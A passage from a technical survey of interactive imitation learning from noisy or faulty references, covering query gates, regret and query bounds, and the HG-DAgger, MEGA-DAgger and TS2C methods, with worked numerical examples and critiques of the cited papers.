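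The proof extends the agreement between learner and reference one step at a time. An average error rate of e over T steps could fall entirely on one step, so after the first round the learner matches the reference's first action with probability at least 1 − Te. Each further round extends the agreement by one step and lowers this probability by at most another Te. After T rounds, the learner matches the reference for a whole run with probability at least 1 − T²e. Each step is worth at most 1 in reward, so a run with a mismatch loses at most T, and the expected loss is at most T³e.

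To keep that loss below ε, the error rate e must be ε/T³. Let N_a(e, δ) be the number of labels an ordinary active learner needs to reach error rate e with probability 1 − δ, and let N_p(e, δ) be the number needed with random examples. The totals are then

RAIL: T · N_a(ε/T³, δ/T)

Behaviour cloning: T · N_p(ε/T², δ)

RAIL has the stricter error target, but in favourable cases N_a grows only with ln(1/e), while N_p grows with 1/e. With T = 100 and ε = 1, and without constants or δ, RAIL needs about 1,400 labels and cloning needs 1,000,000. (The paper prints a logarithm in its own cloning example too, which contradicts its formula for N_p.)

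The logarithmic saving depends on which examples the learner can query. Sharma (2026), in *When Can Unlabeled Data Pools Replace Membership Queries?*, studied classifiers that split the space with a flat boundary through the origin. If a learner can invent any example, the number of labels it needs grows with ln(1/ε), where ε is now the classifier's error rate. A learner that must choose from a pool can nearly match this if the pool covers every direction or its opposite, and if no flat slice through the origin holds a positive share of the examples. When either condition fails, the number can grow with 1/ε, even with an unlimited pool. RAIL's pool contains only the states that the current policy reaches, and a car that stays in its lane leaves most directions empty. RAIL's saving could therefore be much smaller than the example suggests.

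RAIL also wastes queries in its early rounds, when the policy is poor and its runs end in falls that the method should avoid. Judah and colleagues therefore tested a practical version, RAIL-DW, which makes one query per round and keeps all earlier labels. It trains five policies on bootstrap samples and runs each one in the simulator. It then scores each state by multiplying the policies' disagreement about the action by how common similar states are in the runs, and queries the state with the highest score.

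On a task where a cart balances a pole, RAIL-DW reached the best possible score after 30 to 35 queries, while labelling the reference's own run took about 100 queries to come close. Active learning over all possible states did badly on this task and even worse on the bicycle task. RAIL-DW also lost much of its advantage on both tasks when it ignored how common a state was. On a task of marking stress in English words, a learner that ignored the state distribution did fairly well, probably because that task has few useless states to query. An older gate, which queries when the learner's confidence falls below an automatically chosen threshold, stopped querying too early on the cart and word tasks, and the researchers could not find an adjustment that worked on all their tasks.

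RAIL assumes that the reference always gives the same answer in the same state. It allows for a reference that the learner cannot copy exactly, but the loss then also includes the smallest achievable error rate multiplied by T³.

### One label per run

A learner can save labels without any gate. In STAGGER, a version of DAgger that Li and Zhang (2024), in *Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning*, propose, the reference labels one randomly chosen state from each run, and the learner updates at once. With probability 1 − δ, its shortfall in reward after N labels is at most

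μT · (ln B + 2 ln(1/δ)) / N

Here B is the number of policies the learner can choose from, and μ is the most that one wrong action can hurt performance if the reference takes over immediately afterwards, like the factor u in DAgger's guarantee. Labelling a whole run before each update would add a factor of T to the bound, because most labels would come too late to affect the states the learner visits next.

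Suppose the total reward of a run is at most R, and an interactive label costs C times as much as a recorded one. Cloning's guarantee then requires about R/(μC) times the budget that STAGGER's does, or about 33 times if R is 1,000, μ is 10 and C is 3. If one mistake can ruin the whole run, μ is close to R and STAGGER's advantage disappears. On four simulated robots, STAGGER matched or beat cloning on several tasks with half as many labels, though it gained less on the easier ones.

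This makes STAGGER a useful baseline for selective methods. A gate may beat full DAgger only because it avoids labelling hundreds of similar states from one run, which choosing states at random also does. But Li and Zhang, like Judah and colleagues, assume a reference without noise.

### What repeated answers reveal

Suppose a reference must choose between braking and steering round an obstacle, and braking is right. It answers "brake" 70% of the time. The margin is the probability of the most common answer minus that of the next, so here it is 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. If the answers are independent, a learner can query the same state several times and take the majority. The table gives the chance that the majority is wrong:

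| Answers | Reference right 70% of the time | Right 55% of the time | Right 30% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 45% | 70% |
| 5 | 16% | 41% | 84% |
| 11 | 8% | 37% | 92% |
| 25 | 2% | 31% | 98% |

With a margin of m, 2 ln(1/δ)/m² answers are enough to reduce the chance of a wrong majority to δ. For δ = 1%, that is 58 answers at a margin of 0.4 and 922 at a margin of 0.1. *Interactive Machine Learning* (2025) gives the same rate and points out that this number does not grow when the developer will accept only a smaller error from the learner. Once the learner has found the better action, its error in that state is zero.

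In the last column, the reference has a systematic error. Its margin is also 0.4, but in favour of the wrong action, so every extra answer makes the learner more likely to be wrong. The answers are as consistent as those in the first column, with "brake" and "steer" swapped. A gate that stops querying when the learner is confident will therefore stop just as soon, and the learner will confidently steer when it should brake.

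### Querying when the margin is in doubt

A learner rarely meets the same state twice, so it has to combine answers from similar states. Sekhari, Sridharan and colleagues (*Selective Sampling and Imitation Learning via Online Regression*, 2023) do this with a model that predicts how likely the reference is to answer with each action. They assume that the reference has a fixed score for every action in a state, and that a known formula (the link function) turns the scores into probabilities. Each query returns one action drawn at random according to these probabilities. The learner's target is the noiseless reference, the policy that always takes the most probable action.

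An online regression oracle fits the model. This is any procedure that updates its prediction after each label and has a known bound on how much its total loss can exceed that of the best model in its class. The bound is about ln K for a class of K models. For linear models with d inputs, it grows as d times the logarithm of the number of rounds.

At each state x, the method works as follows:

1. The oracle's current model f predicts the answer probabilities, and the learner takes the most probable action.
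2. The learner considers every model in the class that stays close to the oracle's past predictions on the states it has queried. The uncertainty Δ(x) is the largest difference between f and any of these models at x.
3. The learner queries the reference if the margin under f is no larger than a fixed multiple of Δ(x).
4. If it queries, it records the answer and the oracle updates f.

With two actions, one number describes the prediction, the probability of braking minus the probability of steering. Suppose this difference is 0.2 under f and ranges from −0.1 to 0.5 under the other plausible models. Then Δ is 0.3, which exceeds the margin of 0.2, so the learner queries. After more labels, the range might shrink to between 0.1 and 0.3. Now Δ is 0.1, braking is more probable under every plausible model, and the learner doesn't query.

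The proof rests on the fact that, with high probability, the true model always stays among the plausible ones. When the learner doesn't query, the true model must then favour the same action as f, so the learner takes the noiseless reference's action. (The paper's proof sketch prints "not equal" for the signs of the two predictions at this point, but the next step needs them to be equal.)

This gate does not use observed disagreement. The learner also records the answers that agree with its own action, because the model needs them to estimate the probabilities.

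### The regret and query bounds

Sekhari and colleagues call the method SAGE for single decisions and RAVIOLI for runs of many steps. RAVIOLI's bounds depend on these quantities:

- n is the number of runs and T the number of steps in each.
- m is any margin level between 0 and 1. The bounds hold for every m, so the most favourable value applies.
- S(m) is the number of steps, over all n runs, at which the noiseless reference would be in a state with a margin of m or less.
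- L is the total excess loss of the regression oracles, with one oracle for each step of a run.
- D(m) is the eluder dimension, which measures how long a class of models can keep surprising the learner. It is the length of the longest sequence of states in which, at each new state, some model differs clearly from the truth despite nearly matching it on all the earlier ones.

Regret is the reward that the learner loses over all n runs compared with the noiseless reference. Up to constants and logarithmic factors, with high probability,

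regret ≤ T · S(m) + T · L / m²

queries ≤ T · S(m) + T · L · D(m) / m²

If the reference's margin stays above some m along its own path, S(m) is zero. Both bounds then grow more slowly than the number of runs, so the query rate falls towards zero. Halving the margin quadruples the remaining term, as in the example with repeated answers.

The bounds describe how the number of queries grows, but they are not useful for setting a query budget. For runs of 50 steps, a margin of at least 0.4, an eluder dimension of 10 and 1,000 candidate models for each step, L is about 345 and the query bound is about 1.1 million, even without the hidden constants. A learner that queried every state would need about 21,600 runs to make that many queries.

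Some of these queries are unavoidable. For single decisions, Sekhari and colleagues construct a class of √n models for n decisions in which any learner making fewer than √n queries has regret of at least √n on some problem. If the cases come independently from a fixed distribution, the disagreement coefficient, which is smaller, can replace the eluder dimension. They prove this replacement only for single decisions.

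Choosing the less common of two nearly equal answers can also lose more over a long run than in a single decision. In SAGE, this choice loses at most m. In RAVIOLI, it can send the car down a different road, so the loss in the bound can be as large as T. Both figures can overstate the harm. If a reference passes an obstacle on the left half the time and on the right half the time, either choice may be fine, but the margin is still zero, so the query bound allows a query on every visit.

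### Why only the noiseless reference's states matter

DAgger's proof evaluates the learner on the states it visits. With a noisy reference, this approach would require a clear margin in all those states, including ones a sensible driver would never reach. Sekhari and colleagues consider this unrealistic because a person who drives confidently in ordinary traffic may hesitate in an emergency.

RAVIOLI avoids the requirement because its learner can leave the noiseless reference's path only at a state it queries. Until its first wrong action in a run, the learner has taken the same actions as the noiseless reference, so it makes that mistake in a state the noiseless reference would also have reached. If the margin there is small, the state is already counted in S(m). If the margin is large, the model's prediction must have been wrong by an amount comparable to m. Each such error adds about m²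 to a total that the oracle guarantees can't exceed roughly L, so there are at most about L/m² of them. Each run with a wrong action adds at most T to the regret, and summing over these runs gives the regret bound.

After a departure, the learner may still query the reference in every remaining state of the run, even the hopeless ones. The bicycle example illustrates this waste. RAVIOLI limits how many runs it can affect but doesn't prevent it within a run.

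### Recorded runs and live queries

With a noisy reference, recorded demonstrations can be almost useless. Sekhari and colleagues construct a task in which any method that learns only from demonstrations requires on the order of 2ᵀ of them for runs of T steps, or about a billion when T is 30. This holds even though the reference favours one action by a clear margin in every state. A slip changes all the states that follow, and long runs rarely avoid one. If the reference slips at 20% of steps, only about one 31-step run in 1,000 contains no slip.

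Sriraman and colleagues extend this result to general tasks and give matching limits. The number of recorded runs needed can grow as (1 − η)^−(T+2), where η is the error rate. At η = 0.2, this factor is about 1,600 for 31 steps and almost 8 billion for 100. If the learner can query the reference on its own runs and knows the kind of noise, about T² ln B/(ε²(1 − η)²) runs are enough to get within ε of the clean reference, where B is again the number of candidate policies. The reference labels every state of each run, so the number of labels grows with T³. *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* (2026) gives a similar rate for learners that model the long-term value of actions. They need at most on the order of T³Q²/ε² queries, times a logarithmic measure of the size of the model class, where Q is the largest possible value.

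When the noise is unknown but the clean reference always takes the same action, Sriraman and colleagues need about ln B/(ε(1 − α(1 + ρ))²) runs. Here α is an upper limit on the error rate, and ρ is the largest probability that an error produces any one action. The expression 1 − α(1 + ρ) is the smallest margin the clean action can have over the next most likely action, and it is again squared in the denominator. If every error produces the same wrong action, ρ is 1 and the guarantee requires an error rate below one half, but if errors are spread evenly over 1,000 actions, the guarantee still holds at an error rate of 99%.

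In an extreme example from an experiment on school maths problems, the reference was a small language model that sampled its words so randomly that it solved none of the problems. A learner that always wrote its own most probable token still learned to solve some of them, while cloning and standard on-policy distillation solved none. A reference's success rate can therefore be a poor measure of how useful its labels are, provided its errors are scattered.

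Of these results, only those of Sekhari and colleagues come from a selective gate. Sriraman and colleagues query every visited state, so their bounds show that noisy labels can be enough, but not how many labels a gate could skip.

### Several noisy references

Sekhari and colleagues also allow M references with different strengths, such as one driver who knows motorways and another who knows city streets. The learner models each reference separately, and each query collects an answer from all M. A fixed rule, known to the learner in advance, combines the references' probabilities into one decision. The rule might take the majority, or the majority among references whose margin in that state exceeds a set level. The learner's target is the combined policy, which can be much better than any single reference. The bounds keep the same form, with the oracle losses summed over all M models. A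 state counts as a close call if small errors in the models could change the combined decision.

They tested this on the cart-pole task with one, two, three and five references. Each reference acted perfectly while the cart was in that reference's zone and randomly elsewhere, and the learner followed whichever model was most confident. For the same number of queries, this learner outperformed one that queried the same noisy references at every step. With several references, a rival method that picks the single best reference for each state never solved the task, although it had access to the reward. With one reference, the selective learner took longer than DAgger to reach the best score but made far fewer queries.

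This test suits the method unusually well because each reference was purely random outside its zone, so its margin was zero where it was unreliable. A reference that was consistently wrong outside its zone would have a large margin there, and a rule that follows the most confident model could choose it over a correct but less confident one.

### Acting only where models of the reference agree

All these bounds assume the learner can start a new run after a failure. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) drops this assumption. Its example is a sales representative who emails clients and cannot restart a relationship after a serious mistake. In this setting, the reference may act randomly, and its behaviour may depend on everything that has happened so far.

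The learner starts with a list of possible models of the reference and gives each a prior weight. Whenever the reference acts, Bayes' rule raises the weight of the models that gave that action a high probability. The learner then ranks the models by weight and considers only those whose weight is at least α times the combined weight of that model and all those ranked above it. The learner's probability of taking each action is the lowest that any of these models gives it. These minimums usually add up to less than 1, and with the leftover probability the learner queries the reference, which then acts instead.

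Suppose three models have these weights and predictions:

| Model | Weight | Brake | Steer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

With α = 0.2, model B qualifies because 0.3 is more than 0.2 × 0.9, but C does not because 0.1 is less than 0.2 × 1. The learner brakes with probability 0.7, steers with probability 0.1 and queries with probability 0.2. With α = 0.05, model C also qualifies. The learner then brakes with probability 0.2, steers with probability 0.1 and queries with probability 0.7. A smaller α therefore makes the learner more cautious, so it queries more often.

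EnsembleDAgger's variance across trained copies is a rough practical analogue of this rule, but the two treat randomness differently. If all the plausible models agree that the reference passes an obstacle on either side with equal probability, a learner following this rule picks a side at random without querying.

Write w for the prior weight of the true model, |A| for the number of actions and θₜ for the probability of a query at step t. Then the expected value of Σ θₜ³, over an unlimited number of steps, is at most

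s = |A| α⁻³ (24/w + 12)

Because the sum is finite, the query probability must tend to zero, although the total number of queries may be infinite. The true model stays among the serious models forever with probability at least 1 − α/w, so α should be several orders of magnitude smaller than w.

Cohen and colleagues illustrate the method with a simulated travel agent who chooses restaurants for three fussy clients. The learner has 531,441 candidate models and α is 10⁻¹⁴. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, it averaged 487 queries per run, and no client ever left. Most steps had no restaurant request, and the learner queried on about 4% of the steps that did. If every model starts with equal weight, s is about 2 × 10⁵⁰. The bound therefore proves that queries eventually become rare but not how soon, and the learner made far fewer queries than the bound could predict.

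### What the learner guarantees about unlikely events

As long as the true model is among the serious ones, the learner's own probability for an action can't exceed the reference's, because the learner uses the minimum over those models. Queries add at most θₜ times the reference's probability, so the learner is at most 1 + θₜ times as likely as the reference to cause any given action. These factors multiply across steps. If θₜ were 0.2 for ten steps and zero afterwards, an accident with a one-in-a-million chance under the reference would have a chance of at most about six in a million.

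The formal theorem is much weaker because it has to cover every way the query probabilities could develop. For an event that has probability p under the reference within t steps, the bound is roughly t²s/[ln(t²s/27p)]³. It falls to zero as p does, but extremely slowly. With the travel agent's value of s, it drops below 1 only if p is less than about e^(−6 × 10¹⁶), even for a single step. The theorem therefore protects only against events that the reference would practically never cause. It also requires the environment to react the same way to an action whether the learner or the reference chose it.

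Systematic errors are outside this protection, because a habitual mistake is a likely event under the reference.

### Which assumptions hold in practice

| Assumption | Guarantees that need it | Holds for | Fails for |
|---|---|---|---|
| The reference always gives the same answer in a state | RAIL, STAGGER | The rule-based driver used to test SafeDAgger | People whose steering varies |
| The answer probabilities in a state don't change over time | RAVIOLI | Labels with artificial random noise | An operator who tires or changes strategy |
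| The learner's models include the true reference | STAGGER, RAVIOLI, Cohen and colleagues | Simulations that draw the reference from the learner's own class | The robot arm that blocks its own camera |
| The learner can start a new run after a failure | RAIL, STAGGER, RAVIOLI | Simulators | Clients, or a car on a real road |
| There is a fixed list of actions | RAIL, RAVIOLI, Cohen and colleagues | Labelling words | Steering angles, unless the developer divides them into steps |

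Cohen and colleagues concede that a model class containing the true reference is often unavailable. Choosing α is also difficult because it requires estimating the prior weight of an unknown model. Their framework can represent a person who tires only if one of the candidate models describes the same pattern of fatigue.

RAVIOLI is also hard to compute. It has to search every plausible model at each step, which Sekhari and colleagues consider impractical beyond simple classes such as linear models, and it requires the number of runs in advance. For the cart and pole, they used a network with four hidden units and replaced the exact search with an approximate one, so their theorems do not quite cover the gate they tested. The approximate search also required them to tune a penalty weight by hand.

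## MEGA-DAgger: filtering the labels of several faulty experts

MEGA-DAgger learns to race from several faulty references. It builds on HG-DAgger, the human-gated method that several of the earlier experiments used for comparison. MEGA-DAgger checks what happened after a reference acted and deletes the labels for actions that led towards a collision. When references conflict, it keeps the label with the safer and faster result. The methods in the previous section can average out random slips only if the right action is the reference's most common answer, but MEGA-DAgger does not rely on that condition.

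### HG-DAgger: a person as the gate

Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018), in *HG-DAgger*, argue that DAgger's constant changes of control feel like lag and can make people overcorrect, which spoils the labels. In their method, human-gated DAgger, the learner drives until the person sees it enter a dangerous situation. The person then takes uninterrupted control, steers the car back to safety and presses a button to return control. Only the steps that the person drives enter the training data.

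HG-DAgger also derives a threshold from these takeovers. The learner is an ensemble, as in EnsembleDAgger, and its doubt combines the variances of the copies' outputs:

d = √(v₁² + v₂²)

Here v₁ is the variance of the steering commands and v₂ the variance of the speed commands. If they are 0.03 and 0.04, the doubt is 0.05. HG-DAgger logs the doubt at each takeover and sets the threshold τ to the average of the last quarter of the log. After 40 takeovers, for example, τ is the average doubt at the last ten, when the learner was closest to its final form. EnsembleDAgger lacked such a procedure. HG-DAgger uses τ only to mark the states in which the finished learner is likely to fail, not to decide who drives during training.

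Kelly and colleagues tested HG-DAgger on a two-lane road where the car had to weave between stationary cars. Each learner started from 10,000 labels of a person's driving and gained up to 2,000 more in each of five rounds. In simulation, the trained HG-DAgger learner collided 12 times as often per metre when it started in a state with doubt above τ as when it started below τ, and it left the road 20 times as often. DAgger's learner became unstable in the later rounds, when it drove more of the time. Kelly and colleagues suspect that the person's labels had deteriorated by then.

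Kelly and colleagues also trained and tested policies on a real car with simulated obstacles. Over 5,000 steps, the cloned policy had one collision and left the road six times, DAgger's had one of each, and HG-DAgger's had none. They warn that this is too little driving to draw firm conclusions, and the gap between DAgger and HG-DAgger is only two incidents.

The scheme assumes that the person is right, so it records their actions while they drive without checking whether those actions helped. The person's timing also affects the threshold τ. Someone who reacts late takes over in less familiar states, which probably raises τ and makes more of the road count as safe. Kelly and colleagues accept that their method does not suit tasks where people can't spot danger and react to it quickly.

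Later evidence suggests that uninterrupted control may not be enough for good labels. *Q-OIL* had eight people supervise a simulated robot on three tasks and scored their actions with the value function of a trained policy. Their corrections scored worse than full human demonstrations. People may also keep control for too long. In *AutoIntervene* (2026), automatic switching led to a higher average success rate across seven robot tasks than switching by a person. The paper argues that when people keep controlling the robot after the recovery, the extra data dilutes the corrective data.

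### A safety score for each recorded step

Sun, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *MEGA-DAgger*, keep HG-DAgger's loop but have several references take turns, each supervising one run per round. Whenever a reference has control, the method computes a safety score for its driving:

hₜ = (xₜ − xₚ)² + (yₜ − yₚ)² − α²

σₜ = hₜ₊₁ − (1 − γ)hₜ

Here (xₜ, yₜ) is the car's position at step t, and (xₚ, yₚ) is the position of an obstacle, such as the other car or the nearest point of the track boundary. The minimum safe distance α is 0.42 metres in the experiments. The margin h is positive when the car is more than α from the obstacle and negative when it is closer. The constant γ, between 0 and 1, sets how quickly the margin may shrink.

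Suppose γ is 0.2 and the car is 1 metre from a wall, so h is 0.82. The next value of h must be at least 80% of that, which is 0.66. If the car is 0.95 metres from the wall one step later, h is 0.73 and the score is positive. If it is 0.85 metres away, h is 0.55 and the score is −0.11. The car is still twice the minimum distance from the wall, but it is approaching too fast. With γ at 1, the score would turn negative only when the car was closer than the minimum distance. The score therefore depends heavily on γ, which the paper's parameter table omits.

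When the score turns negative, the run ends and the filter also deletes the preceding 70 steps, because the driving probably went wrong before the danger appeared. Sun and colleagues trained ten preliminary policies with values from 0 to 100 and chose 70 because it gave the most overtakes and the fewest collisions.

The inequality behind the score comes from control theory. *Enhancing Feasibility and Safety of Nonlinear Model Predictive Control* (Zeng, Li and Sreenath, 2021) describes controllers that choose each action so that σ never falls below zero, which keeps a system safe if it starts safe. MEGA-DAgger applies the inequality to actions that a reference has already taken, so it lacks this guarantee, and Sun and colleagues call their score a heuristic.

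The formula for h above has a plus sign where the paper has a minus. The minus is almost certainly a misprint, and anyone reimplementing the method should use a plus. The minus appears in both the first version, by Sun, Yang and Mangharam (2023), and the 2024 revision, but it makes little sense in a measure of distance. If the x-axis runs along the track, a car 5 metres behind an obstacle would have a margin of 24.8, but a car 5 metres to the side of it would have a margin of −25.2 and would fail the test while driving safely. Zeng and colleagues describe the safe set in terms of distance constraints, and one of their examples adds the squared terms.

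The score depends on where the car ends up after the expert's action, not on the learner's choice. The filter can therefore catch a mistake that the expert and learner share, which a disagreement gate misses. It also keeps a label that differs greatly from the learner's action, as long as the car stays clear of obstacles.

Outcomes are an imperfect measure of the reference's actions because they also depend on what happened before it took over. If the learner is speeding toward a wall and the reference brakes as hard as it can, the car still gets closer to the wall for the first few steps. The score may then turn negative, and the filter may delete a correct response to an emergency. This is more likely when the reference takes over late.

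### One label for similar observations

Individually safe labels can still conflict, as when one reference policy passes a slower car on the left and another passes it on the right. *Imitation Learning for Combinatorial Optimisation* notes that such variety can enrich the training data but can also degrade the learner unless some step aggregates or filters the labels. When labels conflict, MEGA-DAgger keeps one and discards the others.

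The observation is a laser scan, a list of distances to the nearest surface in 1,080 directions, of which the learner receives 108. After each run, the method compares the new scans with all the stored ones by cosine similarity:

similarity(O, O′) = (O · O′) / (‖O‖ ‖O′‖)

A value of 1 means that the two scans are proportional. Scans with a similarity above 0.95 count as the same situation. Within such a group, each label gets a combined score, which is its safety score plus the car's speed, after both have been rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The label with the highest total then replaces the others. In this invented example, safety scores in the data range from 0 to 0.8 and speeds from 2 to 8 metres per second:

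| Reference | Safety score | Speed (m/s) | Rescaled safety | Rescaled speed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 6.0 | 0.25 | 0.67 | 0.92 |
| B | 0.6 | 4.0 | 0.75 | 0.33 | 1.08 |
| C | 0.5 | 5.5 | 0.63 | 0.58 | 1.21 |

C wins although B was safer and A was faster. All three scans stay in the data, but each is now labeled with C's action.

Cosine similarity is a risky way to match laser scans. Suppose a car is slightly too close to the left wall, so the left half of its scan reads 3 metres and the right half reads 4. This scan and its mirror image have a similarity of 0.96, so the rule treats the two situations as the same, even though one car should steer right and the other left. Cosine similarity also ignores scale, so a stretch of track matches another of the same shape that is twice as wide. The safety score tends to be higher when obstacles are further away, so the rule tends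 to favour the label from the wider stretch, even if it is wrong for the narrow one.

The 2024 revision tested the effect of the threshold. At a threshold of 1, the rule never changes a label. When the threshold was too low, the rule grouped situations that needed different actions, and the learner didn't learn the desired behaviour. The best results came at 0.95. The first version of the paper gave the threshold as 0.99, but both versions report identical main results, so it isn't clear which setting produced them.

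### Experiments with one faulty reference

Sun and colleagues used a simulator for F1TENTH, a competition for one-tenth-scale self-driving cars. The learner had to overtake one opponent, and each run ended with an overtake or a collision. The reference was based on the program that won a 2022 race. That program divides the track into two lanes and changes lanes when the opponent is in the way. To create a faulty reference, the researchers made the program reverse its steering with a chosen probability.

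They first tested the safety filter alone, with one reference at a time and 1,000 training runs for each error probability. The filter removed more data as the reference got worse:

| Probability of reversed steering | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of recorded steps removed | 22% | 28% | 34% | 49% | 69% | 82% |

MEGA-DAgger compares its filter with HG-DAgger trained on the same reference, with the same amount of data deleted at random. The filter led to clearly more overtakes and fewer collisions. Because the comparison holds the amount of data and the kind of reference fixed, the gain must come from which labels survived or from the filter ending runs early.

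The filter worked even at error probabilities of 0.5 and above, where repeated queries would not have helped. At 1.0, every steering label is reversed, yet the learner still overtook in about 30% of test runs. Sun and colleagues explain that reversed steering can take the car past the opponent on the other side. The 18% of labels that the filter kept differed from the original program's but were often good enough for the task.

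The filter misses some faulty labels, though. Performance fell as errors increased, both with the filter and with random deletion, and the removal rates suggest one reason. If half of the recorded labels are reversed and the filter deletes only 34% of all labels, at least 24% of the remaining labels are still reversed. When a reference had an error probability of only 0.1, the filter deleted 22% of its data, so it probably also removed many correct labels that came shortly before a dangerous moment.

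### Five references and a better learner

The main experiment used five references, each with an error probability of 0.5 and a different random seed. The table gives averages over five trials:

| Driver | Collisions | Overtakes |
|---|---|---|
| Reference 1 | 34.0% | 65.7% |
| Reference 2 | 40.1% | 59.4% |
| Reference 3 | 29.1% | 70.6% |
| Reference 4 | 39.2% | 60.5% |
| Reference 5 | 31.7% | 68.1% |
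| Average of the references | 34.8% | 64.9% |
| MEGA-DAgger's learner | 21.2% | 78.1% |

The learner's collision rate was 13.6 percentage points lower than the average reference's and 7.9 points lower than the best one's. The standard deviations are between 1.6 and 3.6 points, so these gaps are unlikely to be due to chance. Unlike plain DAgger, MEGA-DAgger uses a safety score, which pushes the learner past its references by supplying information that the labels lack.

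Sun and colleagues attribute the result to the references' complementary strengths. Their plot of the collisions from 200 test runs per driver shows that the references tended to crash in different parts of the track, so where one failed, another could usually provide a good label. If all five went wrong at the same bend, the filter could delete their labels but not replace them, and the learner would have the least data where driving was hardest.

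MEGA-DAgger also beat HG-DAgger by about 45% on both measures, and HG-DAgger with the safety filter by about 15%. The larger gap is expected, because about half of plain HG-DAgger's training labels may have been reversed, and a learner that averages such labels would steer almost straight ahead. The smaller gap is harder to interpret because both versions of HG-DAgger learned from a single reference, while MEGA-DAgger had five. The difference therefore combines the benefit of more varied references with the benefit of resolving their conflicts. Since HG-DAgger had only one reference, the comparison also doesn't test the paper's claim that HG-DAgger can barely learn from multiple imperfect experts.

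The threshold test in the 2024 revision partly fills this gap. With the similarity threshold set to 1, MEGA-DAgger still filters labels but does not resolve conflicts between them, and it performed worse than with a threshold of 0.95. This supports the conflict rule, although the revision presents the results only as a plotted surface, without a table of rates or a measure of their variation.

The revision also reports a test on a real F1TENTH car, in which a learned policy safely overtook a slower opponent on a straight. The test shows that the policy can run on real hardware, but without a count of attempts and collisions, it provides little evidence of reliability.

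### Decline after 300 runs

The learner performed best after about 300 training runs. By 1,000 runs it was overtaking less and colliding more. Sun and colleagues conjecture that undesired data built up in the training set, which is plausible because the filter lets some bad labels through in every round and the aggregated dataset keeps them. The researchers don't say whether the table above shows the best learner or the last one. A developer would need validation runs to know when to stop, as DAgger's final step already requires.

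The way the artificial references take over may also contribute. The paper doesn't specify what triggers a takeover, but some of the same researchers had simulated HG-DAgger's human driver before. In *A Benchmark Comparison of Imitation Learning-based Control Policies for Autonomous Racing*, Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2022) used a program that took control whenever its steering differed from the learner's by more than 0.1 or its speed by more than 1. If MEGA-DAgger's references used the same rule, a reversed steering command would itself cause a takeover, however well the learner was driving. As with any filter on observed disagreement, the share of bad labels would then grow as the learner improved, and the safety filter would have more to remove. The paper doesn't include a test with a fixed takeover rule based on danger, which could settle this.

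The conflict rule might also leave old errors in the dataset. According to the text, the best label replaces all the others in its group, but the pseudocode returns only the labels from the newest run. If the program follows the pseudocode, a bad label already in the dataset stays there even when a better one arrives.

### How far a hand-built score reaches

A distance-based filter works well on reversed steering, because that fault quickly brings the car close to a wall or the opponent. Many human faults, such as braking far too early, weaving gently within the lane or never trying to overtake, leave the car at a safe distance, so the filter keeps those labels. The conflict rule may replace the slowest ones, but only if another reference was faster in a similar scan.

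The score also reflects the developer's priorities. Safety and speed have equal weight, so a label with a rescaled safety of 0.3 and the highest possible speed beats one with a safety of 0.9 and a speed of 0.3. Sun and colleagues suggest that other tasks could use other measures. For a racing car, the distance to a wall and the current speed are obvious choices and easy to compute in a simulator. It is much harder to write a formula for how well a cloth is folded, and a score that misses an important aspect of the task would consistently select bad labels.

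A developer with a good score could also use it as a reward and train the policy by reinforcement learning. Sun and colleagues reply that a reward guides all of training and usually needs careful design, while their score only ranks actions that a reference has already taken. This is a fair argument for filtering, because a learner that maximised speed and distance directly might find absurd ways to raise them, while a filter can choose only among actions that a reference took. TS2C uses another signal from outside the two policies, an estimate of future reward.

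People, rather than a formula, could judge the labels. *Counterfactual Behavior Cloning* (2025) points out that someone then has to spend time and effort watching and grading many demonstrations. An interactive method collects new labels in every run, so each run would require more grading.

Sun and colleagues suggest learning confidence scores automatically as future work, and *Imitating the Imperfect* (Pan, Lu and colleagues, 2026) takes this approach. It assumes that each reference mixes good and bad behaviour in an unknown proportion, and trains a classifier to predict which reference produced each state-action pair. Suppose reference A behaves well 80% of the time and reference B 20%, and both supply equal amounts of data. A clearly good pair then has an 80% chance of coming from A, and a clearly bad one 20%. The classifier's estimate of this chance therefore indicates the pair's quality.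 The method alternates between updating these quality scores and re-estimating each reference's skill, then uses the scores as a reward for further training.

In simulated control tasks, this method outperformed earlier ones even when every reference behaved well only 5% to 15% of the time. But it needs references that differ in skill. If A and B both behaved well half the time, every pair would be equally likely to come from either, and the classifier would learn nothing about quality. MEGA-DAgger's five references, which all had the same error probability, come close to this case. The demonstrations alone also don't show which of the two kinds of behaviour is good, so Pan and colleagues need at least one answer from an expert.

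## TS2C: intervening on expected return instead of disagreement

MEGA-DAgger deletes bad labels after a reference has supplied them. TS2C (Teacher-Student Shared Control) instead keeps a mediocre reference from taking over while the learner is doing something reasonable. Xue, Peng and colleagues (2023) motivate it with a driving example in *Guarded Policy Optimization with Imperfect Online Demonstrations*. The learner pulls into a free lane to overtake a slow car, but the cautious reference prefers to stay behind. A rule that compares actions, such as SafeDAgger's, gives the reference control because the two policies disagree, and the reference follows the slow car. This happens on every attempt, so the learner never completes an overtake or finds out what return it would bring.

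TS2C's gate compares expected returns instead of measuring disagreement. The return is the total future reward, with later rewards counting for less. The reference takes over only if the learner's action would reduce the expected return by more than a set amount.

### Both rules in one state

As before, π is the learner and π\* the reference. Let Q(s, a) be the expected return if the car takes action a in state s and the reference drives from then on, and let V(s) be the expected return if the reference drives from the start. The reference takes control when

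Action-based rule: Σₐ π\*(a | s) ln π(a | s) < τ

Value-based rule: V(s) − Σₐ π(a | s) Q(s, a) > ε

The sum in the action-based rule is close to zero when the learner strongly favours the reference's usual action, and it falls as the two policies diverge.

Suppose the car is behind the slow vehicle and has three options, with Q values of 50 for following, 49.5 for pulling out and 10 for drifting onto the verge. The reference chooses them with probabilities 0.90, 0.08 and 0.02, so V is 49.16. The thresholds are τ = −1 and ε = 1.2, and the table compares two possible learners:

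| | Learner that overtakes | Learner that drifts |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of following | 0.10 | 0.85 |
| Probability of pulling out | 0.88 | 0.05 |
| Probability of drifting | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| Score under the action-based rule | −2.16 | −0.43 |
| Who drives under the action-based rule | Reference | Learner |
| Expected loss of return | 0.4 | 3.2 |
| Who drives under the value-based rule | Learner | Reference |

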